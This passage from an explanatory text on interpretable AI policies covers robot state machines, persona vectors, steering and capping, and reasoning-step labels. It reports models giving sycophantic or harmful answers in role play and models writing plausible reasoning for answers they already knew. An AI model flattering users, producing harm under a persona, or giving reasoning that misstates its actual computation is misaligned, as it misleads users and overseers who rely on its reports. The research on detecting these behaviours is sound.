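| Neural network choosing every action | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| One program found by hill climbing | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.88 |

In a larger test with 32 seeds, the trained chooser's scores were similar except in Farmer, where the average fell to 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.22.

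Lin and colleagues also tested the policy on longer tasks than it had trained on. When they made three of the tasks up to 16 times as long, its score dropped less than the scores of two earlier program-based methods. The longest run took about 48,000 steps.

The last column shows results for hill climbing, which repeatedly changes parts of a single program and keeps the best version. The resulting policy contains no neural network, so it is fully readable. It also scored highest in Inf-Harvester, where the agent does much the same thing throughout. The chooser justified the loss of readability only in the four tasks that require switching between different kinds of work.

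In those four tasks, choosing among the same programs at random reduced the score to almost nothing. Nearly all of the reward therefore depends on the chooser, even though it acts only once per program, while a program may take dozens of actions.

The choices may still be simple. For Inf-DoorKey, Lin and colleagues give a sequence of eleven programs that takes Karel through all four rooms. If Karel could repeat that sequence, the sequence would be a readable replacement for the chooser. A random order is a much weaker comparison than a sensible fixed one, and the Atari agents in the previous section needed only a fixed sequence.

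### Partly readable

Lin and colleagues call their policy "only partially or locally interpretable". People can follow what happens once the chooser has picked a program, but they cannot see why the chooser picked it.

The readable programs don't always divide the task as a person would. Inf-DoorKey requires picking up markers, placing them, and moving between rooms. Lin and colleagues match the five programs to these three skills, but program 5 appears under both picking up and placing, and it occurs four times in the sequence of eleven. A user who sees "program 5" therefore has to work out from the grid which of the two it is doing. The search rewarded programs for being useful and different from each other, which doesn't guarantee that each has a single purpose.

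To make the chooser readable too, they applied Koul and colleagues' extraction method. Extraction was easier than with the Atari agents because the chooser's only memory is the last program, which is already a discrete state, so they only had to turn the grids into codes. The resulting diagrams have 4 codes for Inf-Harvester, 11 for Inf-DoorKey and 31 for Farmer.

In the Farmer diagram, a single arrow can be labelled with 17 observation codes. The label shows that program 1 leads to a certain next program after observations such as O2, O4 and O5, but the codes have no descriptive names. A more useful label would be "the field is full, so start collecting". To check whether the diagram contains such a rule, one could collect all the grids that correspond to an arrow's codes and count how many show a full field.

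Lin and colleagues say that using fewer codes simplifies the diagram but reduces performance somewhat. They give no scores for the extracted machines, so it isn't clear whether a machine could replace the chooser or only approximates it.

### How L* infers a state machine

ENAP starts from recordings of a robot at work and infers the state machine with a modified version of L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* reconstructs a hidden machine from the answers to queries about it. It treats two histories as leading to the same state if every continuation gives the same result after both.

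*Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates L* with a machine that reads strings of the letters a and b and outputs "yes" if a string contains even numbers of both a's and b's. L* can request the machine's output for any string. It can also propose a complete candidate machine, which a teacher either accepts or rejects by returning a string that the candidate gets wrong.

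1. L* asks about the empty string, "a" and "b". The answers are yes, no and no, so it needs at least two states. After asking about "aa" and "ab", it proposes a machine with one "yes" state and one "no" state.
2. The teacher returns "bb". The correct answer is yes, but the proposed machine answers no. L* had put "a" and "b" in the same state, yet adding an a to each gives "aa" (yes) and "ba" (no). It therefore separates them and adds "then a" to its list of tests.
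3. The next proposal has three states and fails on "abb". This time L* had merged "b" with "ab". Adding a b gives "bb" (yes) and "abb" (no), so "then b" becomes another test.

The final table has four different rows, one for each state.

| History | Then nothing | Then a | Then b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no | no |
| a | no | yes | no |
| b | no | no | yes |
| ab | no | no | no |

A person can recognise the four states as the combinations of odd and even counts. L* finds the states without naming them.

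A robot needs more than yes or no as output, so ENAP uses a Mealy machine. This kind of state machine has a finite set of states Q, a starting state q₀, a set of possible inputs and a set of possible outputs. Two rules define its behaviour:

next state = δ(current state, input)

output = λ(current state, input)

The output depends on both the state and the input, whereas in a Moore machine it depends on the state alone. The coffee-and-mail reward machine fits this definition, with events as inputs and rewards as outputs. In ENAP, the inputs are codes for what the robot observes and the outputs are movements. Both rules give probabilities because recordings can continue differently from the same situation.

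### From robot recordings to phases

Pan and colleagues build the controller in five steps:

1. An encoder turns each camera image and robot pose into a list of numbers. A clustering algorithm groups similar lists and gives each group a symbol.
2. A recurrent network condenses the history of symbols and actions into a short summary. Its training pulls neighbouring summaries together while the symbol stays the same and pushes them apart when it changes.
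3. The modified L* treats histories with sufficiently similar summaries as one state. If a recorded next step resembles no known state, it adds a new one. It then checks the machine against test recordings and adds states wherever no path through the machine fits.
4. Each transition stores the average of the movements recorded along it.
5. A second network, the residual network, learns to correct this average by imitating the recordings.

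Training repeats the whole procedure, since correcting the movements also changes the encoder and therefore the symbols.

This version of L* has no teacher and can only look up what happened in the recordings. If nobody dropped the peg during a demonstration, the machine contains no transition for a dropped peg. The test for merging histories is also weaker, because ENAP compares summaries against a similarity threshold that people set, whereas the original algorithm compares what happens next. A stricter threshold produces more states. Pan and colleagues found that an intermediate value gave the highest success rate, so the number of phases in the explanation partly reflects what worked best for control.

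A language model named the phases, such as "Hold", from representative images. In a Lego task, the automaton has a loop on "Align", so the robot repeats the adjustment until the camera image looks right for inserting the brick. An observer who sees the robot hesitate over the brick can tell from the loop that it is trying again.

Other parts of the structure match human categories less well. When the blue brick could start in six places, the machine had three branches, because it grouped places that lay along the camera's line of sight. The same task might have had different branches if the camera had been mounted elsewhere.

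The published diagrams may also differ from the machines that controlled the robot, because Pan and colleagues clustered the data again with k-means to remove noise when they analysed the structure. As with the pruned Atari diagrams, these diagrams are faithful explanations only if the controller uses the machines they show.

### Success rates and data savings

The simulated tasks included stacking two cubes in either order and inserting a peg into a hole, each with about 400 recordings. The comparison included vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements.

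| Controller | Parameters (millions) | Stacking cubes | Inserting a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert policy | 3 | 98.3% | 86.7% |
| ENAP with the expert's encoder | 3 | 98.8% | 85.6% |
| ENAP with a general image encoder | 23 | 76.0% | 63.2% |
| Gaussian mixture policy | 46 | 73.6% | 53.1% |
| π₀ (vision-language-action) | 3,289 | 73.4% | 51.6% |
| OpenVLA (vision-language-action) | 7,652 | 69.8% | 42.3% |

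The encoder makes a large difference. The expert learned from specially shaped rewards or a motion planner, so its encoder already captured what matters in the task. The general encoder therefore allows a fairer comparison with the other methods. With it, ENAP leads the next best policy by ten points for the peg but by only about two for the cubes, and the two-point lead is within the reported variation.

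Pan and colleagues also trained the cube-stacking controllers on a quarter of the data, or about 100 recordings. ENAP still performed well, while the others became much worse. They report that ENAP outperforms vision-language-action models by up to 27% when data are scarce. They attribute this to the state machine, which gives the network the order of the phases, so the network has to learn only the corrections.

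On a real robot arm, with about 25 recordings per task, ENAP succeeded in 88% of attempts at stacking Lego, 94% at sorting cans and 94% at moving a clothes hanger. A fine-tuned π₀.₅ model with 3.4 billion parameters reached 59%, 76% and 65%. All six figures are multiples of one seventeenth, which suggests 17 trials per task. If so, ENAP sorted the cans successfully 16 times against 13 for π₀.₅, a difference that could easily be chance. Over all three tasks, the totals would be 47 against 34 out of 51 (counting half-successes with the Lego), which is much harder to explain by chance.

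ENAP can also reuse the encoder of a large existing model, such as the vision-language-action model FLOWER. With FLOWER's encoder, ENAP completed a fixed sequence of five subtasks in 96.8% of attempts, compared with 90.6% for FLOWER itself. In a harder five-subtask sequence, where the robot has to open a drawer before putting a block in it, ENAP succeeded in 28.2% of attempts and FLOWER in 15.9%. ENAP completed the first three subtasks of the harder sequence in 95.5% of attempts, so most of its failures came when lifting a second block and stacking it. A diagram of all five phases shows this weakness only if it includes a success rate for each phase.

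### Who chooses the branch?

ENAP's state machine lists the possible next phases, but at a branch it may not determine which one follows. Pan and colleagues demonstrate the algorithm on a small grid with two recorded routes to the goal. Both routes pass through cells 0, 4, 8 and 9. One then goes down to cell 13 and the other goes right to cell 10, and they meet again at cell 14. The machine correctly branches at cell 9, but the two histories are identical up to that point, so they cannot explain the choice.

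In the Lego task, the automaton branches at the "Grasp" phase, where the brick may be in either of two places. According to Pan and colleagues, the residual network implicitly guides the choice. It uses the camera image to move the arm towards one of the places. The controller then receives the next symbol and enters the matching phase, so the readable automaton follows a decision made outside it.

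The average movement may not determine the choice either. The controller needs this average before the next transition is known, and the paper's formula averages all the movements recorded for the current phase and symbol. Like the delivery robot's two opposite swerves, these movements can average to one that leads to neither place, so the residual network has to make the whole decision.

This ability to keep alternatives apart is nevertheless one of ENAP's strengths in control. In another task, the robot had to push a T-shaped block to one of two targets after learning from the mixed recordings of two specialists, one per target. With the expert's encoder, ENAP reached one of the targets in 94% of attempts, compared with 50% for the best of the three other methods. It reached the nearer target in 84% of attempts. The diagram shows both routes, but the preference for the nearer target appears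 to lie in the network.

### Measuring what the residual does

ENAP computes each movement as

whole action = average action for the transition + residual

The state machine supplies the first term and the network the second. A simple way to measure the unexplained part is to divide the total size of the residuals by the total size of the whole actions:

ratio = Σ‖residual‖ / Σ‖whole action‖

The following numbers are invented. A robot takes 90 steps to reach a hole and 10 to insert a peg. Each action gives the movement in millimetres along three axes, and the table shows a typical step in each phase.

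| Phase | Average action | Residual | Whole action | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | (20, 0, −5) | (1, 1, 0) | (21, 1, −5) | 0.07 |
| Insert | (0, 0, −2) | (1.5, −1, 0.5) | (1.5, −1, −1.5) | 0.80 |

The ratio over all 100 steps is only 0.07 because the long reaching movements dominate the total. During insertion, the residual is almost as large as the action, so the state machine explains much less of the few millimetres of movement that determine whether the peg goes in.

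Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the robot succeeds in 85% of attempts with the residual and 10% with the residual set to zero throughout. If the success rate is 83% when the residual is removed only during "Reach", and 12% when it is removed only during "Insert", then the state machine explains how the robot gets to the hole but not how it inserts the peg.

The ratio isn't a true percentage, because the two terms can cancel. For example, an average action of 10 millimetres forwards and a residual of 9 millimetres backwards give a whole action of 1 millimetre and a ratio of 9. Removing the residual can also exaggerate its importance, because without corrections the arm soon reaches positions that never occurred in the recordings, and the state machine may fail for that reason alone. Reducing the residual to 75%, 50% and 25% of its size would show whether performance declines gradually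 or drops sharply after a small reduction.

Pan and colleagues report no run with the residual removed. The closest measure they give is the mean squared error between the average action and the recorded one. To turn it into a share, one would have to divide it by the overall variation in the recorded actions, because the same error matters less for a robot that makes large movements. The machine built with the expert's encoder performed best but had a high error. They consider this a good sign, because such a machine captures the rough intention without memorising individual recordings. It is a drawback for explanation, because the network then has to supply more of each movement.

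The opposite test would keep the residual network and remove the state machine, by giving the network the same phase and average action at every step. Because the network also receives the encoder's features from the camera image, it could learn to cancel the average action and compute the whole movement itself. The diagram would then describe the robot's phases without influencing them. ENAP's advantage over the other controllers suggests that the state machine does help, but those controllers also differ in other ways, including size. Retraining the network with the same encoder and no state machine would show how much of the advantage comes from the machine.

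## Named traits and reasoning steps in language models

A language model is a sequential policy, like the delivery robot's. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the state s is the text so far, the action a is the next token, and π(a | s) is the probability of each possible token. The next state is the old text with the new token added. If the model works as an agent, some of its tokens form a tool call, such as a command to run a program, and the program's output is added to the text before the model continues.

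Both forms of explanation can apply to language models. Researchers measure how strongly named traits, such as sycophancy, appear in a model's internal activations as it answers. They also divide the reasoning that many models write before an answer into named steps, such as planning and checking, and count how often one step follows another.

### A direction for each trait

For every token, each layer of a language model produces an activation, which is a list of usually thousands of numbers. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, introduced persona vectors, which are directions in the space of activations that correspond to character traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. The method needs only a description of the trait in words, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *Steering at the Source* (2026) describes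 a sycophantic model as one that tells users what they want to hear, and a hallucinating model as one that makes up facts to appear knowledgeable.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, apply the method to evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour:

1. Write prompts that call for the trait and prompts that call for its opposite.
2. Let the model answer both kinds. A second model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers drop answers that fail on either.
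3. Average the activations at one layer over the remaining answers, separately for the two groups, and subtract one average from the other: v = h̄₊ − h̄₋.

The trait score of a new answer with activation h is its projection onto this direction:

score = (h · v) / ‖v‖

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 1) for sycophantic answers and (1, −3) for the others. Then v = (3, 4), which has length 5. An answer with activation (2, 1) scores (6 + 4) / 5 = 2. On this scale the sycophantic answers average 3.2 and the others −1.8, so the new answer's score is closer to the sycophantic average.

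Unlike a behaviour weight, this score doesn't measure a share of control over the output. It can be negative, and the scores of different traits don't add up to 1. The model also doesn't compute its next token by averaging the outputs of separate policies for traits such as evil and sycophancy.

Scores for different traits can also overlap. If the direction for evil is (1, 0) and the direction for impoliteness is (0.6, 0.8), moving an activation 2 units towards evil also raises the impoliteness score by 1.2. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared persona vectors in real models with smaller components of the activations and found that a component for theatrical prose was among the ten closest matches for both evil and hallucination. A melodramatic story might therefore raise both scores without containing any malice or false claims.

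A single trait name can also cover several behaviours. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), examples of sycophancy fell into two clusters, and detectors trained on one cluster worked poorly on the other. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the sycophantic answers used to build their vector seldom validated the user's emotions. A vector built from such answers may miss sycophancy that takes the form of emotional validation.

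### From scores to behaviour

*Neural Transparency* (2025) compared a model's trait scores with the trait levels its instructions called for. The fit was good for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity (R² between 0.73 and 0.90), moderate for sycophancy (about 0.56) and weak for hallucination (0.34). But a score that fits the instructions may still not predict what the model will do.

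Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing prediction in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each model, they subtracted its average activation when playing the roles from its average activation when answering as itself. A high score on the resulting direction means the model is close to its usual assistant character.

They tracked this score over simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. It stayed high when the user wanted help with coding or writing, and fell when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. Plotted over time, the score rises and falls much like the delivery robot's weights. It depended mostly on the user's latest message, which explained between 53% and 77% of the variation.

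To see whether a low score predicts harmful behaviour, the researchers asked the model to play a role, measured the score of its first answer, and then made a harmful request. The correlation between distance from the assistant character and the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so the score accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. One reason the correlation wasn't higher is that the score measures only distance from the assistant character, not direction. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far away, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

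Even a strong correlation would not show that the activation caused the harmful answer. The instruction to play a demon was still in the text when the harmful request arrived, so it could have produced both the low score and the harmful answer. To find out whether the activation affects the answer, researchers have to change the activation while keeping the text the same.

### Steering and capping

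The usual intervention is steering, which adds a multiple of the trait's direction to the activation while the model writes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use

h ← h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

where μ is the typical length of an activation at that layer and c sets the strength. With c = 0.1, the added piece is a tenth as long as a typical activation.

Steering a model towards evil raised the judge's average evil score for it from about 1.5 to between 8 and 23 out of 100, depending on whether the test was a description, a dialogue or a story. The standard deviations were 23 to 31 points, which suggests that many answers hardly changed while some changed drastically.

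Lu and colleagues also used a gentler intervention, activation capping, which changes an activation only if its score is below a floor τ. With v scaled to length 1, the rule is

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If τ is 5 and the score is 3, the rule adds 2 units of v to raise the score to 5. If the score is 7, nothing changes. On 1,100 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers through role play, capping reduced such answers by nearly 60% with little effect on tests of ability. Since the prompts were the same with and without capping, this is good evidence that the activations contributed to the harm. However, the best floor was close to the average score of an ordinary assistant answer, so capping must also have altered many answers in which the model hadn't drifted.

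A successful intervention doesn't prove that the direction is correctly named. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), vectors for critical roles such as "skeptic" and "judge" reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-built vector in one model and 98% as much in another. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that vectors from very early in training could steer the finished model, although they were about 70 degrees away from the vectors extracted at the end of pretraining. Many directions can make a model less sycophantic, so reducing sycophancy with one of them doesn't show that the model normally uses it to decide whether to flatter.

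### Putting names on reasoning steps

Reasoning models reason at length in writing before they answer. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) label the parts of this text with six names. One of their examples is a riddle about something that has cities but no houses, forests but no trees, and rivers but no water (a map).

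| What the model writes | Label |
|---|---|
| It has come across a riddle | Initialising |
| The answer must contain cities but no houses | Deduction |
| Cities have buildings and roads | Adding knowledge |
| Perhaps a city without homes, but that doesn't fit | Example testing |
| Perhaps something that displays cities | Backtracking |
| A later idea may be a stretch | Uncertainty estimation |

The boundaries are debatable even here. The model gives up its idea in the fourth row, but "backtracking" begins only in the fifth.

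Three other studies use similar labels. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) looks for the sentences that most affect the answer. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) and *PRISM* (Chang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) count transitions. Language models assigned the labels in all four studies.

| Study | Number of labels | Labeller | Agreement with people | Intervention |
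|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | 6 | GPT-4o | None reported | Steering, for four labels |
| Bogdan and colleagues | 8 | GPT-4o | None reported | Replacing single sentences |
| Li and colleagues | 8 | GPT-5 | 86.3% | None |
| Chang and colleagues | 4 | Qwen2.5-32B | None reported | Changing the prompt only |

Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes missed a behaviour or reported one that wasn't there. Li and colleagues provide the best check on this kind of automatic labelling. They use labels that the mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld developed from hundreds of hours of recordings of students thinking aloud, according to *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025). People labelled 7,067 sentences by hand, and GPT-5's labels matched theirs for 86.3% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.83 (1 would be perfect).

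A match rate of 86.3% with human labels is high for single sentences, but a transition needs two correct labels. If errors are independent, both labels match the human ones in only 0.863² ≈ 74% of transitions. Counts of rare transitions are the least reliable, because a few mislabelled common transitions can outnumber the real cases.

### A transition matrix by hand

Suppose a labeller divides one piece of reasoning into ten steps: set up, compute, compute, check, compute, check, check, compute, compute, answer. Of the five transitions from "compute", two lead to another computing step, two to a check and one to the answer. Dividing each count by its row total gives the transition matrix.

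| From | To compute | To check | To answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Check | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

The matrix also gives the expected number of steps to the answer. Let x be this number from "compute" and y from "check". Then

x = 1 + 0.4x + 0.4y

y = 1 + 0.67x + 0.33y

The solution is x = 8 and y = 9.5. The answer is 9 steps from the set-up step, as in the example.

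Chang and colleagues built such matrices for four small reasoning models on mathematics and science questions, treating each block of text between blank lines as a step. The table compares runs that ended in correct answers with runs that ended in incorrect ones.

| Transition | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Compute → compute | 0.734 | 0.683 |
| Compute → check | 0.132 | 0.172 |
| Check → compute | 0.342 | 0.283 |
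| Check → check | 0.421 | 0.466 |

They conclude that failed runs tend to get trapped in unproductive checking, but the numbers support a milder claim, that each stretch of checking was slightly longer in failed runs. With a 0.421 chance of continuing to check, a stretch lasts 1 / (1 − 0.421) ≈ 1.7 steps on average, compared with about 1.9 steps at the failed runs' 0.466. The failed runs were much longer overall, with 265 steps against 149.

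*Beyond Scalars* (2026) reports a larger difference using three other labels: reflection, exploration and certainty. In incorrect reasoning, certainty was followed by reflection about half the time, twice as often as in correct reasoning.

Knowing the step before the current one also helps predict the next step. Averaged over all runs in Chang and colleagues' data, a computing step led to a check 13% of the time when it followed another computing step and 27% of the time when it followed a check.

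The label "final answer" is also misleading, and "candidate answer" would be a better name. More than half of the steps labelled "final answer" led to a step with a different label, most often a check. In failed runs of at least 100 steps, the model typically first stated an answer 28% of the way through and gave answers in eight separate stretches.

Like the abstract policy graphs in the first section, these matrices give the frequency of each transition but not its condition. *ReJump* (2025) comes a little closer to giving the condition by naming the moves between steps, such as derivation, verification and backtracking. A reader who sees "backtracking" knows that the model has abandoned a line of thought, but not why it did so.

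### Do the transitions affect the answer?

Li and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts from the labels whether an answer is correct. Moving from exploring an idea to monitoring progress raised the predicted chance of a correct answer, while moving straight from exploring to verifying or answering lowered it. They present these findings as associations. Difficult problems could produce both more exploring and more wrong answers, even if exploring helps.

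An experiment with prompts by Chang and colleagues shows why this caution matters. They asked one model to be concise, or to explore several paths before deciding. The probability of moving from computing to checking rose from 0.205 to 0.284 with the first instruction and 0.331 with the second. In the comparison of correct and incorrect runs, this transition was more common in the incorrect ones. Yet accuracy rose slightly, from 35.9% to 38.9% with the first instruction and 37.9% with the second. These gains of six and four questions out of 198 could easily be chance, but they give no sign that the extra transitions to checking did harm.

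Venhoff and colleagues intervened on the reasoning steps. They computed a direction for each label, much like a persona vector, by subtracting the overall average activation from the average around sentences with that label. Adding the backtracking direction made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. Steering also worked for uncertainty, example testing and adding knowledge. The researchers left out initialising and deduction because these aren't specific to reasoning models. They measured how much of each behaviour the models wrote, not whether the models solved more problems.

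Bogdan and colleagues tested the effect on the answer directly. For each sentence in 20 pieces of reasoning, they let the model continue 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. From the second group they kept only the runs in which the model wrote something with a different meaning instead. The sentence's importance is the difference between the two sets of answers, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

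importance = Σ p′(answer) · log(p′(answer) / p(answer))

Here p is the share of runs that give each answer with the original sentence, and p′ is the share with a replacement. If 80% of runs end in "19" and 20% in "20" with the original, and 30% and 70% with a replacement, the sentence's importance is about 0.58. The importance is 0 if the shares are the same.

Sentences that involved planning or expressed doubt had the most influence. One problem asked how many binary digits are needed to write the hexadecimal number 66666. The model first got 20 by counting four bits for each of the five digits, and its chance of reaching the correct answer fell. In sentence 13 it switched to converting the number to decimal first, and the chance rose sharply. It then reached the correct answer, which is 19 because the first digit needs only three bits.

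When the researchers used a simpler test, interrupting the model after each sentence and forcing it to answer at once, sentences that performed computations appeared most important. This test misses the influence of plans, which can make later computations almost inevitable, because the model must answer before it can carry out the plan.

Low importance scores also need careful interpretation. Sentences that check a result scored low, but confirming a correct result shouldn't change the answer. A sentence that performs a calculation can also score low if the model does the same calculation a few lines later when that sentence is missing.

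### Written reasoning and the actual computation

A robot's phase diagram describes movements that happened, whereas a reasoning trace describes a computation that may differ from the one that produced the answer. A model could compute the answer to a familiar problem immediately and then write a plausible derivation. A labeller would correctly mark that derivation as planning, computing and checking, and the transition matrix would look normal.

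*Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) gives some evidence that this happens. The researchers varied whether the prompt contained the final answer, and found that models' performance depended mainly on seeing the answer and much less on the reasoning steps in the prompt. The models wrote coherent reasoning towards an answer they were given, but did poorly when they had to deduce it from a chain of reasoning alone. The researchers suggest that models often rationalise an answer they already know or anticipate. However, few real questions include the answer, so the experiment shows that models can do this but doesn't measure how often they do.

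Bogdan and colleagues likewise warn against assuming that written reasoning matches the internal process. Their results do show that the text affects the answer, since replacing some sentences changed it. Each sentence becomes part of the state from which the model chooses its next token. But a sentence can influence the answer for a reason other than the one it states. "Let me check this another way" might help because it leads to a real second calculation, or because such phrases often come before a change of answer in the training data.

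Tool calls are easier to verify. If a coding agent writes that it will test its program, the log shows whether the test ran and its result, but not whether the agent's next change to the program was a response to that result. Researchers could check this by giving the agent a different test result at the same point and comparing what it does next.

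## Testing whether the names, weights and transitions are true

Giving a coding agent a different test result checks one stated reason for one action. An explanation built from behaviours or subtasks contains many such claims, and they need different kinds of test. It makes sense to test the names first, because proving that "give way to a person" slows the delivery robot is of little use if the network with that name responds to a shiny floor.

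### Does the name fit?

Most of the evidence comes from ProtoPNet and its successors. ProtoPNet is the part-by-part bird classifier from which PW-Net took its similarity score. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) tested six of these networks, plus a method that only extracts concepts, with people recruited online.

Participants first judged each prototype by itself. They accepted 95% of the prototypes from a network called TesNet, and 66% of those from ProtoPNet, as showing a relevant part of the bird, car or animal. They then saw prototypes next to the regions that the networks had matched to them in new pictures. They found the two similar in only 43% of cases for TesNet, 40% for ProtoPNet and fewer for the other methods. A prototype can therefore make sense to people even when the network matches it to something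 that looks quite different to them.

In a third experiment, people guessed ProtoPNet's decision from its ten strongest prototypes and were right 96% of the time. This doesn't contradict the poor resemblance scores, because each prototype came with a code number for its class and a confidence level, so participants could work out the answer without comparing any pictures. The experiment also used only pictures for which ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's decision. For ProtoPool, another of the networks, ten were enough for only 12% of decisions.

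In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2023) asked 15 people to guess which of ten everyday classes a set of prototypes came from. Participants were right 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% with ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. But only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's seemed useful to every participant. The researchers also inspected the matches themselves and found that ProtoPNet matched a prototype of a snowmobile's skis to wheels, tracks and whole vehicles. When they rotated a picture of a western grebe by 25 degrees, one of the three closest prototypes was a patch of background from a picture of another species.

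A prototype with a clear picture and sensible matches can still count towards the wrong class. *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (2025) describes a network that separates handwritten zeros from other digits with 99.83% accuracy. One of its four prototypes looks like a clear zero, and the twelve test images closest to it were all zeros. Yet its output weights favoured "other digits" by 66% to 34%. The network classified all twelve images correctly, so the other prototypes must have outweighed this one. In a related experiment with all ten digits, the network learned to display its prototypes as sharp digits even though they were frozen at random values, so a sharp picture is weak evidence of what a prototype does.

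PW-Net avoids this fault because people set its weights by hand, and nobody would give "right turn" a weight that steers left. Its learned similarity could still fail the resemblance test. Researchers could check this by mixing frames that score high for "right turn" with frames that score low, then asking people who can't see the scores which ones resemble the example.

### Does the score carry only what its name says?

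CW-Net, the robotaxi's wrapper, is a concept bottleneck model, so its output depends only on its scores for named concepts. In these models, information leakage occurs when the scores carry information that the concepts' names don't cover and later layers use it.

Suppose a car has two concepts, "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle", and drives on an empty road that is sometimes wet. It learned from human drivers who slowed down when the road was wet. Both concepts are always false here, but reflections on the wet road shift their probabilities slightly.

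| Road | Close to cyclist | Approaching stopped vehicle | Rounded to yes or no | 10 × (cyclist − vehicle) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.10 | 0.20 | no, no | −1 | Keep speed |
| Wet | 0.20 | 0.10 | no, no | +1 | Slow down |

The last layer slows the car when the result in the fifth column is positive. It has learned to detect a wet road from two concepts unrelated to water. The display shows two low probabilities in both cases, so the driver can't use it to tell the two cases apart.

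*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where H is uncertainty in bits, y is the output to predict, c the yes-or-no concepts and ĉ the probabilities. If half the scenes are wet, the rounded concepts leave 1 bit of uncertainty about the action and the probabilities leave none. The leakage is 1 bit, which is everything there is to know about the action.

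Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) produced the same effect with real images in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. A second network then classified the digits as odd or even from only the first network's two probabilities. True concept labels would have been useless, since every answer was "no", but the second network reached 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

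The first network was trained before the odd-or-even task was introduced, so its training did not reward it for encoding extra information for that task. Information leaks because a concept's probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", which reveals something about the image as a whole. Even with 100 meaningless concepts, defined by random cuts through the data, the probabilities predicted odd or even with 92% accuracy. Rounding them to yes or no lowered the accuracy to 78%, so rounding reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

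Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. Those two determine the answer when they have the same sign, which is half the time. Otherwise a model without leakage has to guess, so its accuracy can't exceed 75%. The trained model exceeded 90% because its scores for the two named concepts also contained information about the third number.

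CW-Net drove almost as well as the original planner even though most of its alarms were false, which leakage could explain. Engineers could round its probabilities to 0 or 1 and replay the recorded drives to see how much the driving depends on the exact probabilities.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a stricter test. The researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training images, so the labels no longer describe them, and retrain the model. If predictions depend on what the concepts mean, accuracy should fall to chance, which is 10% for ten classes, and any accuracy above that is leakage. Their model passed, while an older one with continuous concept scores leaked strongly.

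A low leakage score can also be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the model with almost no measured leakage bypassed its concepts altogether and predicted its answer from the image.

Recent methods reduce leakage but don't eliminate it. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a leakage penalty during training, which cut measured task leakage by 30% and concept error by 51%. MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (2026) describes a method that extracts concepts from what a trained network has learned and allows only five per prediction. It was more accurate than other concept bottleneck models but less so than black-box models, and its developers still list leakage as an open problem.

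*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model that uses nothing else must perform badly. With 22 concepts for 200 bird species, a model without leakage reached 47.6% accuracy, while a model with 500 additional unnamed numbers reached 73.3% and recognised the named concepts about equally well. It also used them in much the same way. For a typical species, the two models shared 4.3 of their five most important inputs, about as many as two separately trained models without leakage did.

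This is a strong argument for allowing unnamed information, but it supports putting that information in a separate, visible channel. An engineer can switch off 500 extra numbers and measure how far the action changes, much as one can measure the residual's share of a robot's movement. When the same information is encoded in the decimals of the "close to cyclist" value, the engineer can't remove it without altering the concept.

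### Does changing the explanation change the action?

An explanation implies what would happen if its stated cause were different. Researchers can write down that prediction, make the change and compare.

| Explanation | Change | Prediction | Result that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot slowed to give way to a person | Remove the person but keep the shiny floor | The "give way" weight falls and the robot speeds up | Weight and speed stay the same |
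| The car stopped for a stopped vehicle | Set that concept to zero for every candidate trajectory | The planner no longer prefers to stop | It still prefers to stop |
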